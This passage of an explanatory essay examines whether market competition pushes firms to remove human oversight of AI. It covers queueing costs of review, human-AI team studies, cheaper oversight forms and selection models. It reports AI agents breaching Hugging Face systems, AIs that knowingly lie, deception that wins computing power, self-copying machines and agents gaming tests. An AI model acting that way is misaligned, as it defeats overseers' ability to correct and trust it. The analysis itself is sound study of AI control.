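Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. They ran this main test on that model alone, so it is unclear how well the seven models in the comparison could follow the game. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, contrary to what *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest. GPT-5-nano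 played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the theory.

### Funds that can't stop and customers that don't start

Competitors can also adopt a technology, gain nothing from it and be unable to give it up. Economists and biologists call this a Red Queen race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies the idea to investment funds that use AI to find patterns in prices. Funds with similar AI systems, trained on similar data, find the same patterns and trade on them until the profit disappears.

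Meng and Chen measure this by a pattern's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its extra return. The half-life is ln 2 / (θ + δ), where θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade without AI and δ is the rate that AI trading adds. They set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. At what they take to be current adoption, the half-life is 18 months, so δ must be about 0.027 a month, more than twice θ. In the Red Queen equilibrium, the extra returns from AI just cover its cost.

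Meng and Chen say that a fund that gave up AI would fall behind faster competitors, like an owner in Marx's example who went back to the old method. But in their formula for a fund's payoff, the pressure comes from a separate term for career concerns, which rewards managers for using AI when it is more common in the industry than in their peer group. Their proof that a Red Queen equilibrium exists requires this term to be large enough. The managers are a little like the hockey players who feared ridicule, because they keep using AI partly to avoid hurting their careers by looking different. The model can also have a second stable state in which few funds use AI, which makes it closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

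In a simulation that Meng and Chen tuned to resemble real filings, funds' portfolios became 42 percent more alike between 2013 and 2024. This is weaker evidence than a change measured in the filings themselves. They count a fund as having adopted AI if it uses AI to make forecasts or build portfolios. Such a fund could still have a person approve every trade, so even a real Red Queen race in forecasting need not remove human oversight.

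*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches almost the opposite result, that people may rationally decline to buy from a more capable AI. In the simplest version, a person trades with an AI company, the total amount of money is fixed, and each side always divides its spending the same way. Each dollar the person spends on their own production gives them a benefit of *a*, and each dollar spent with the AI company gives them *b*. Even if *b* is larger, buying everything from the company may not be best, because the person can spend that money again only if the company buys something from them.

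Suppose the company spends a share *q* of its money with the person. If the person buys nothing from the company, they end up with all the money and get *a* in each period. If they buy everything from it, they hold only *q*/(1 + *q*) of the money in the long run, which is at most half. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if *b* is at least twice *a*. If the company spends a quarter of its money with the person, *b* has to be five times *a*. If the company needs nothing that people make, a person who buys from it gradually loses all their money, however good its products are. Cai and colleagues conclude that, in equilibrium, much weaker agents would not buy from a superintelligence and would get no benefit from it.

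But the two-party model includes no rival firms, so no one in it can lose business by declining. The lender that keeps its officers might refuse to buy an AI service for these reasons and still lose its borrowers to a lender that bought it. A firm that has to pay its staff this month may also be unable to wait for the long run. The model does show that a better product doesn't by itself compel anyone to buy it.

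### What the modellers have to choose

Nobody measured the lenders' payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 2. If a lender that removed oversight while the other kept it earned 2.9 instead of 4, both could safely keep it even if failures cost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection to the case for racing, which it sets out as a prisoner's dilemma. It explains that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. It then disputes the order, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

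Even for someone with no rivals, whether delegating is worthwhile can also depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, consider an unskilled worker who can do a training task alone for a reward of 10 or hand it to AI for 15. Doing it alone is better in the long run because it gives the worker a 30 percent chance of becoming skilled, and skilled workers earn 100 on new kinds of problems where AI earns 1. These numbers are illustrative. If AI handled new problems nearly as well as skilled workers, the worker would have much less reason to practise.

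The prize for coming first matters just as much. In the experiment with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who makes one Unsafe move against an always-safe rival raises their expected score by 44 points, from 59 to 103. Without the prize of 100 points, the gain would be less than one point. A large prize may suit a race to invent something, but the lenders are not in such a race. A lender that answers more slowly loses some borrowers but can still compete for others the next day. Models of races to develop AI may therefore exaggerate the pressure on firms that only use it.

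Finally, the outcome depends on who bears the loss when things go wrong. Suppose removing oversight causes an expected loss of 2.5. A lender that bears all of it will keep its officers whatever its rival does. If the lender bears only 30 percent, its own loss is 0.75 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Yang and colleagues describe a model by Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) in which part of the damage falls outside the company. In the model, companies save on wages by automating, but people who lose their jobs buy less, and competition can lead companies to automate more than is good for the economy.

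A catastrophe that hits everyone can be an even weaker deterrent. Suppose that if either lender removes oversight, both lose an amount *D*. A lender whose rival has already removed oversight loses *D* anyway, so it earns 2 more by removing its own, however large *D* is. The two lenders can still keep oversight if they trust each other and *D* is more than 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a more extreme race, in which the winner gains so much that waiting loses its value and the players act as if the shared danger did not exist.

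## Whether human control costs performance, and for how long

The competition argument depends on the assumption that a firm gains something lasting by removing human oversight. The most obvious gain is speed, since a decision that needs a person's approval has to wait until that person is free.

Suppose a loan officer takes six minutes on average to review an application, so she can handle ten an hour, and the AI system sends her eight. She has time for all of them, but they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms when several come close together. In the simplest standard queue model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. μ is the number of applications she can review in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive. With eight arrivals an hour, an application takes 30 minutes on average, of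 which 24 are waiting. With 9.5 arrivals, it takes two hours. With ten, the backlog grows without limit, because she can't make up the time she loses in quiet spells.

The two-day wait at the lender that reviews every loan could therefore come from a six-minute check. If two days means 16 working hours, a single officer would cause that delay if about 9.94 applications arrived an hour. A second officer sharing the same queue would cut it to about eight minutes. Hiring removes most of the delay but adds wages, and no number of officers can bring the delay below six minutes. The wage bill also grows with the AI's output, because a lender whose system makes ten times as many decisions needs nearly ten times as many officers, while a rival that approves loans automatically needs only more computing power.

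How much the remaining six minutes matter depends on the customer. A home buyer waits weeks for surveyors and lawyers, so a mortgage lender loses nothing by taking six minutes longer, or even two hours. But someone comparing two lenders on a phone may accept the first offer that arrives.

### When the first to act takes the gain

Stock trading is the best-measured case in which a short delay can lose a trader the whole opportunity. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time for messages from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5, according to *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013).

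Traders paid for such speed because the same shares, in effect, trade in both cities. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the contract's price jumps, anyone who buys the fund before its sellers update their prices makes an almost certain profit. Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth some $75 million a year. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to seven, compared with 400 for a blink. The median profit per unit traded stayed the same, so competition did not reduce the reward for being fastest.

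Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the races directly, using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, so they could see who had lost. Each of the 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next trader by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading in those stocks, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

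No trader who had to approve each order could win any of these races. The performance gap here is as large as it can be, and it has lasted. But it barely affects investors outside the races. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. A pension fund whose managers take a week to decide what to buy can easily afford that.

The gap also depends on the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so somebody always comes first. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed collecting orders and processing them together in auctions at fixed intervals. In their model, this reduces the value of a δ-second advantage to δ/τ of what it was, where τ is the interval. With an auction every second, a trader who is a millisecond faster keeps a thousandth of the advantage. In the published version (2015), they suggested intervals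 of a tenth of a second.

Neither interval would give a person time to approve a trade. Economists had earlier proposed holding three auctions a day, about two hours apart. By the same formula, being a minute slower would then matter less than one percent as much as it does now. Budish and colleagues worried that such a large change would have unintended consequences, for example in derivatives markets. An exchange could therefore give people time to approve trades, but only by giving up something that many investors want.

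Human approval may also become too slow for cyber defence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI official named Dalton, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately soon. A company that needs a manager's approval to disconnect an infected computer could then lose its whole network while it waits. This is a forecast, with no estimate of how much time defenders will have. Unlike firing a weapon, many defensive steps are also easy to undo. Software can lock an account at once, and a person can decide an hour later whether to unlock it.

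### Whether a person improves the decision

A delay could be worthwhile if the person's involvement led to better decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on people and AI systems working together. On average, these teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) repeats an example in which people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

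The results behind the average varied, according to the summary of the same work in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but better at creating content. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person usually lowered its performance. When the people were better, the combination beat both. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

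The loss still appears in newer experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 study, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If results follow a bell curve, the average combination ranked at about the 36th percentile of the better one's results. The shortfall in 2024 was 0.23, which is within the new estimate's margin of error, so there is no clear trend. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

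A little algebra explains how a reviewer who knows something useful can still make matters worse. Let *p* be the share of the AI's decisions that are right, *c* the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Together they are right this often:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *pf*

The reviewer therefore helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When the AI is right 73 percent of the time, she has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 90 percent, she has to be nine times as likely, and at 99 percent, 99 times. Few people can tell good decisions from bad ones that well, so on this measure a better AI makes a human reviewer harder to justify.

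But this counts all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the officers only review loans that the AI has approved, and that making a bad loan costs the lender 50 times as much as refusing a good one. If the AI is right about 99 percent of these loans, an officer saves the lender money once she is about twice as likely to stop a bad loan as a good one. An experiment that only counts right answers can make such an officer look useless.

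The quality of a review also depends on how hard the reviewer tries. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which people put in more effort when they have the authority to decide. A firm may then do better by leaving decisions to people, even if its AI would decide better, because having authority keeps them attentive. In some cases, improving the AI hurts the firm because employees put in less effort. Athey and colleagues did not test the model against data, but it suggests that a lender should be wary of judging human review by watching officers who believe the AI has in effect already decided.

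Chess shows how the value of human help to a computer can shrink. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a computer during the game. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For some years, a skilled partner could improve on the machine's choices, but chess programs are now so strong that even an expert rarely can. Chess is unusually favourable to machines, though, because both players can see everything relevant on the board and the rules define winning. In lending, by contrast, a loan officer may know that an applicant's main customer is about to close, which the AI cannot see.

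People still contribute a good deal to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an analysis of how the company's researchers use AI agents, found that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If the interventions were necessary, a laboratory that removed its people from such work would fall behind one that kept them.

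The figure doesn't establish that the human interventions were necessary, because some of the tasks might have succeeded without them. It also covers steering an agent towards the right result, which is different from reviewing its work for safety. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. People still chose what to research, while their agents did more than three days' work for each day of human labour.

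### A company that doubled its output

The experiments last minutes or hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

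The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. He and his colleagues attribute a smaller gain, about 46 percent, to AI itself under their most cautious main estimate. They regard their results as an upper limit on what a typical firm would gain, because the company did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

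The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same developer. Towards the end, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

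Oversight fell as a share of the work but grew in total. With three times as many changes, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. To keep reviewing 89 percent of changes, they would have had to do about 31 percent more reviews than they did, and to keep commenting on 39 percent, they would have had to comment on about 86 percent more changes. That is real extra work, but a company would lose much more by giving up AI. A company with the same tools and a few more reviewers might have kept most of the gain.

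It is unclear whether the missing reviews mattered. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of repairs within two weeks. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that is difficult to maintain. If those problems did not increase either, the company had been doing reviews it didn't need, and a rival that dropped them sooner would have gained an advantage. Because the company never did the same work with and without human review, the study cannot show how much faster the company would have been without any.

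Other firms have added human control. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). If approval reduces performance as much as the premise suggests, Amazon is either making a mistake or getting something in return.

### The cheapest oversight that is good enough

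Having a person approve every decision is the most expensive form of oversight, but firms have other choices. According to a summary of their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor discuss audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what it needs for its task.

Suppose the lenders' AI makes 10,000 loan decisions a day, and an officer still takes six minutes to review one.

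| Form of oversight | Human work each day | Added delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every loan | 1,000 hours, or at least 125 officers | Six minutes or more | Mistakes that tired officers wave through |
| Limits set in advance | Updating the rules and reviewing exceptions | Almost none within the limits | Bad loans within the limits |
| Checking a random 2 percent afterwards | 20 hours, or 2.5 officers | None | Most individual mistakes |
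| Monitoring by another AI | Investigating its warnings | Usually seconds | Mistakes that both systems make |
| A power to stop | Someone on duty | None until used | Everything that happens before someone notices |

Checking a sample costs a fiftieth as much as approving everything, and it can catch faults that repeat. If the AI mishandles one loan in 100, a day's sample of 200 loans has an 87 percent chance of including at least one mishandled loan. If it mishandles one in 1,000, the officers need ten days to reach the same chance. That is good enough for small loans, since the lender can correct the fault and absorb the losses, but it is useless for a single loan large enough to ruin the bank.

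Limits can deal with the large loans. If the AI passes only the riskiest tenth of applications to a loan officer, she receives about one an hour instead of 9.5, and the average time for those applications falls from two hours to under seven minutes. The rest don't wait at all. The riskier cases probably take longer to review than average, but she has plenty of time to spare.

Even the fastest markets have limits of this kind. Aquilina and colleagues explain that the London Stock Exchange's computers run automatic risk checks on each order before processing it. People set the checks in advance, and a machine applies them during races between traders that last millionths of a second. Because the exchange applies the checks to every trader, complying puts no trader at a disadvantage.

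AI monitoring can keep up with any volume of work, as the software company found. But if the monitor and the system it watches were trained in similar ways, they may miss the same problems. AI monitoring counts as human oversight only if people investigate what the monitor reports and can act on it. He and colleagues note that research on how well automated code reviewers work has barely begun.

The power to stop AI work does little to slow it until someone uses that power. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and computing for that kind of training fell sharply. In August it restricted its Astra model further, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models for this training fell by another 59 percent in a week, but researchers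 made up for about 85 percent of that fall by moving computing power to other models. OpenAI's figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction must have slowed work on Astra, but it left little of the company's equipment idle.

People with the power to intervene also have to use it in time. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a partly self-driving car crash straight into an object. They had brakes and a steering wheel, but their control was only nominal. The oversight that looks cheapest on paper may therefore be too weak, and a lender might need to combine it with limits and sample checks.

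The premise holds only if even the most efficient combination of controls that leaves people in real control greatly reduces performance. A lender that reviews every decision may well lose to one that reviews none, but it could instead use limits, sample checks and a working off switch. Few people would then be in the loop, but the lender's owners could still correct the system and take decisions back. Approval of each action is hard to avoid only where one mistake could do irreparable harm, and even there it greatly affects performance only if such actions are frequent or urgent.

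### Whether the gap will last

As AI speeds up work, the same human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours to write and a manager six minutes to check. Skipping the check saves 1 percent of the time. If an AI then writes the report in four minutes, the check takes up 60 percent of the total, and a firm that skips it can finish two and a half times as fast. OpenAI expects a similar effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's effort and delaying the rest.

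The client still waits only six extra minutes for the report. The gap widens a lot if firms compete on how much they produce with a given number of people, as software companies might. It widens much less if they compete on how soon a customer gets an answer, because an answer in four minutes is seldom worth much more than one in ten. Trading is the exception because exchanges have a rule that rewards speed, which they could change.

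AI can also speed up the reviewer. If software picked out the relevant facts so that an officer could check a loan in one minute instead of six, she could handle 60 an hour. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average time would fall from two hours to just over a minute. But she might come to check the summary instead of the loan. She would then miss any crucial fact the software left out and approve the loan as quickly as any other.

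In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. If so, a firm that gave up control would perform worse than rivals that kept it, and competition would favour oversight.

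Their case rests partly on the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan lists this gap among the "speed limits" on the spread of AI, along with safety, laws and the need to reorganise companies. He notes that self-driving cars took decades, and that factories had to change how they worked before they could benefit from electricity. OpenAI's researchers have some of the most capable agents but still steer them through many tasks. The software company fits the prediction less well, since its people reviewed more code than before but a smaller share of it.

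Critics have mostly disputed how long this can remain true. *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion, understands Narayanan to expect a gradual path to AI that could run a whole company without human input. If that is right, Narayanan and the writers who fear that competition will force people to hand control to AI disagree mainly about timing. He would reportedly change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026.

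Another objection is that businesses can't see some of the errors their AI makes. Prospect contrasts the essay with the views of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who says that current AI systems sometimes seem to knowingly lie to their users. A lender soon notices if its AI approves people who never repay, but it may not notice if the AI conceals how it reaches its decisions, as long as profits hold up. Competition would then reward only the control that prevents visible losses.

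Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on the AI making errors that cost more than paying people to prevent them. If the AI improved until the loan officers no longer stopped enough bad loans to cover their salaries, a lender that had kept them for the sake of profit would have the same reason to let them go.

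## How strongly markets select against firms that keep control

A lender that kept its loan officers after they had stopped paying for themselves would have higher costs than its rivals. As in other forms of natural selection, how quickly the market removed such lenders would depend on how much human review slowed their growth and how consistently they kept using it.

Reviewing could also disappear without any lender failing, because managers can copy a rival that has dismissed its officers. An equation by the biologist George Price, which Harris (2026) derives in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to differences in growth and a part due to changes in the trait between generations, such as those caused by copying. Suppose reviewing lenders have half the market and don't grow, while the others grow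 by 2 percent a year. After a year, the reviewing lenders' share has fallen by about half a percentage point. If 5 percent of them also copy their rivals that year, their share falls by roughly another 2.5 points, about five times the drop caused by slower growth.

Copying is easier to undo than bankruptcy, since a lender that dismissed its loan officers can hire new ones if its losses rise. If 5 percent of the lenders that use officers to review loans stop each year, and 1 percent of the others start, the share that review settles at about a sixth, leaving aside differences in growth. If competition eliminates slower lenders instead, their share can keep falling toward zero as long as they stay slower.

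### How long displacement takes

Suppose nobody copies anybody. Let *s* be the difference in yearly growth rates, so that 0.02 means about two percentage points. The odds are the reviewing lenders' share of the market divided by everyone else's, and they shrink by a factor of e^(−*s*) each year:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(−*st*)

Reviewing lenders fall from half the market to 1 percent of it in ln(99)/*s* years, or about 4.6/*s*, as the odds fall from 1 to 1/99.

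| Growth gap *s* | Years from 50% to 10% | Years from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 110 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 23 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The competition argument therefore depends on how large the gap is, not just on whether oversight puts firms at a disadvantage. Few business practices last 230 years anyway. At *s* = 1, by contrast, the reviewing lenders would be nearly gone before a legislature had finished debating the matter.

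A small gap can also grow. If *s* started at 0.02 and doubled every three years, the fall to 1 percent would take about 17 years instead of 230. Most of the loss would come in the last few years, so a decade of slow decline would be poor evidence that oversight would survive.

The growth gap also differs from the performance gap. If both lenders reinvest all their profits, and reviewing cuts the return on capital from 12 percent to 10 percent, *s* is about 0.02. If the automatic lender instead uses its savings to charge lower interest rates, and borrowers readily switch lenders, the same cost difference could produce a much larger *s*.

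### Slow firms in real industries

Economists have found that inefficient firms can survive alongside much better ones. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is above five. More productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have examined, but this selection evidently leaves wide differences in productivity.

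This does not quite show that a firm with a permanent handicap can last. Syverson reports that a plant's productivity predicts the next year's with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8, meaning that 60 to 80 percent of a lead or lag typically remains after one year. At those rates, only 8 to 33 percent would remain after five. Some of the plants at the bottom are probably having a bad year or have errors in their figures, but a lender that insisted on reviewing every loan would carry the extra cost every year.

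Management practices are a closer comparison because managers choose them and can keep them for years. Syverson describes a survey by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen that scored more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. Badly managed firms were less likely to survive, yet Britain and France had many of them. Bad management was more common where competition was weaker, and in family firms where the founder's eldest son had inherited the top job. If human review lowered a lender's productivity by a similar few percent, weak competition or indulgent owners might let the lender keep it for a long time.

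The strength of selection also differs between countries. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, compared how much an additional worker or machine would produce at different plants in the same industry. If markets quickly moved workers and capital to the plants that could use them best, these differences would be small. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that reducing them to American levels would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Klenow (2022) lists among the basic facts about the subject that much of this variation persists. However, Hsieh (2014), in *Sources of Productivity Growth*, found that allocation had improved in China but appeared to have worsened in Indian manufacturing since the late 1980s.

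Some of the measured differences may be errors in the data, which can look like badly allocated resources. Hsieh and Klenow acknowledged this problem, and Rotemberg and White (2017) examine it. The factories in these studies also didn't differ in whether people supervised machines, so the studies provide evidence about how fast markets work in general, but not about the cost of oversight.

### What shelters slower firms

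Syverson uses a simple model to explain why less productive firms survive. A firm stays in business if its revenue covers its wages and fixed costs. This sets a minimum level of productivity, and firms above it can coexist even if some are much more productive than others. The most productive firm doesn't take the whole market because its costs rise as it expands, or because customers don't see its products as identical to its rivals'. Before new firms find out how productive they will be, they must pay an entry cost that they can't recover. The higher that cost, the fewer firms enter and the lower the minimum productivity needed to survive.

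Suppose both lenders make 1,000 loans a month, take in $200 on each and have fixed costs of $30,000. The automatic lender spends another $130 per loan and the reviewing lender $160. The automatic lender makes $40,000 a month and the reviewing lender $10,000, which is enough to survive on Alchian's account. Then new lenders enter, and competition cuts the revenue per loan to $185. The automatic lender still makes $25,000 a month, but the reviewing lender loses $5,000.

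Such a market can look stable for years and then lose its reviewing lenders all at once, which the formula for gradual displacement would not predict. What happens to the lender next depends on what shelters it from competition. If its borrowers would pay $15 more to have a person look at their application, it makes $10,000 again. If $10,000 of its fixed costs is for a computer system it has already bought and can't resell, it loses less by staying open than by closing, at least until the system wears out. A licensing rule that kept the new lenders out would have prevented the fall in price.

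AI-run firms might weaken these shelters. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. They expect this to draw investors towards firms that rely on AI. In Syverson's model, such a firm's costs would rise less as it expanded, and starting one would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues also note that employers of people must follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance that have few equivalents for AI.

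But an AI-run lender would still need money to lend, a licence and borrowers willing to deal with it, none of which it can copy. Entry would probably speed up most in businesses that need little besides skilled office work. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much faster the slower firms would then disappear.

### Selection among the AI systems themselves

Even if every lender survived, selection could still change what their AI systems pursue. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that his argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Selection is less Darwinian when a bank deliberately chooses each new version of its software than when programs copy themselves. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels give more weight to the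 danger in a paper that Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, their examples show that an organism needs no great intelligence to manipulate another, as the rabies virus does with mammals.

Harris models a case between these two, in which AIs design their successors but people decide how much computing power each line of descendants gets. The systems that people favour need not improve over time, because a successful AI may design poor successors. If there is a limit to how well a system can do, and every AI has at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, the population ends up with the best performance it can reach. But if deceiving people wins a system more computing power than being useful would, deception spreads too. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead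 of human judgment. A bank might compare its systems by how well their loans are repaid, instead of by how convincing managers find their reports.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices would keep self-copying machines in check. Each machine in their model makes some number of copies of itself, software included, and spends the rest of its effort producing goods for people. The efficient machine makes one copy, just enough to replace itself. A software error occasionally creates a machine that makes more. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one.

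If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies of themselves. Firms then have no reason to power those machines, and an efficient economy can be stable. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the ones that copy themselves too much get as much electricity as the others and spread. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes prove that this is also true when buyers have imperfect information about a machine's output, however precise it is.

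Suppose buyers' information is off by up to 0.1 machines, and errors become linearly less frequent as they get larger, reaching zero frequency at that limit. Buyers detect a machine that makes 1.01 copies only when the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. Even if they then scrap all its copies, its line still grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, each generation. If large errors were as common as small ones, buyers would detect the machine 5 percent of the time and its line would shrink. The proof excludes that case by assuming that the likelihood of an error changes smoothly and so falls to zero at the limit.

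The proof also doesn't establish how long the collapse takes. With an advantage of half a percent per generation, the greedy machines would need about 1,400 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half of the population. No machine could gain a much larger advantage against such strict buyers, though laxer buyers or further mutations would shorten the time. The model assumes that machines pass on their own software, but a lender can usually reinstall the version it wants.

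*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead keeps the AI's objective fixed. Its AI agents pursue their firm's profit, but also an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without doing the work. If agents everywhere neglect useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which draws agents back to it. This correction weakens if neglect also raises the risk of a loss to all firms, because the loss reduces profits but not test scores. The economy can then have two stable states, one with little neglect and one with a lot.

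*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models an economy in which AIs do all the production, and asks whether they could keep one another serving people. In the model, AI farmers grow barley or hops and have to trade to make beer. They give some of the beer to people and invest the rest in new farms, which inherit their principles. A farmer that gives nothing away can invest more, so its principles spread faster.

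Generous farmers can resist by refusing to trade with selfish ones, but this practice can disappear. If farmers check only whether a partner gives beer away, a farmer who stops checking loses nothing, and once enough have stopped, selfishness becomes an advantage again. Chassang's solution is a rule that also excludes anyone who doesn't follow it. If followers of this rule give away half their beer, they outgrow selfish farmers as long as selfish farmers make up less than a third of the population.

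In a finite population with occasional mutations in both directions, however, the selfish farmers almost always prevail in the long run, because they need to reach only a third of the population to take over, while the rule's followers need two thirds. This can take an extremely long time, since by Chassang's formula a single selfish farmer among 100 has about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. To counter the selfish farmers' long-run advantage, he proposes "pragmatic" farmers, who give beer away and exclude others only while they are a large enough majority. In his two-type model, when mutations are very rare and certain other conditions hold, pragmatic farmers make up the whole population at least half the time.

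Chassang also ran simulations in which a language model, GPT-6 Luna, made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. He ran the simulation ten times for each set of principles. Every farm began with instructions to give people at least half its beer, though the pragmatic farms could give 30 percent when a partner didn't share.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Units given to people | Successful trades |
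|---|---|---|---|
| Give beer away | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who give too little | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without such rules | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The strictest rule preserved more generosity than the simpler one, but people received hardly any more beer because the farms refused so many trades. The pragmatic farms did best, but their lead was only borderline significant. Generosity declined under all four sets of principles, and for the first three it averaged about 6 percent over the last 20 rounds.

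Selection in these simulations was much stronger than in most industries. Forty of the 100 farms died each round, and those that invested most gained most of the replacements. If half the farms gave away half their beer and the rest were identical but gave away none, the generous farms would fall to 1 percent of the population in about 20 rounds. Each farm also revised its principles every round to improve its results, and had a one in four chance of having a principle rewritten. Some of the generosity must have disappeared through rewriting, much as lenders can drop reviews without going out of business. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper, so those rates are weak evidence of how fast the change would happen elsewhere.

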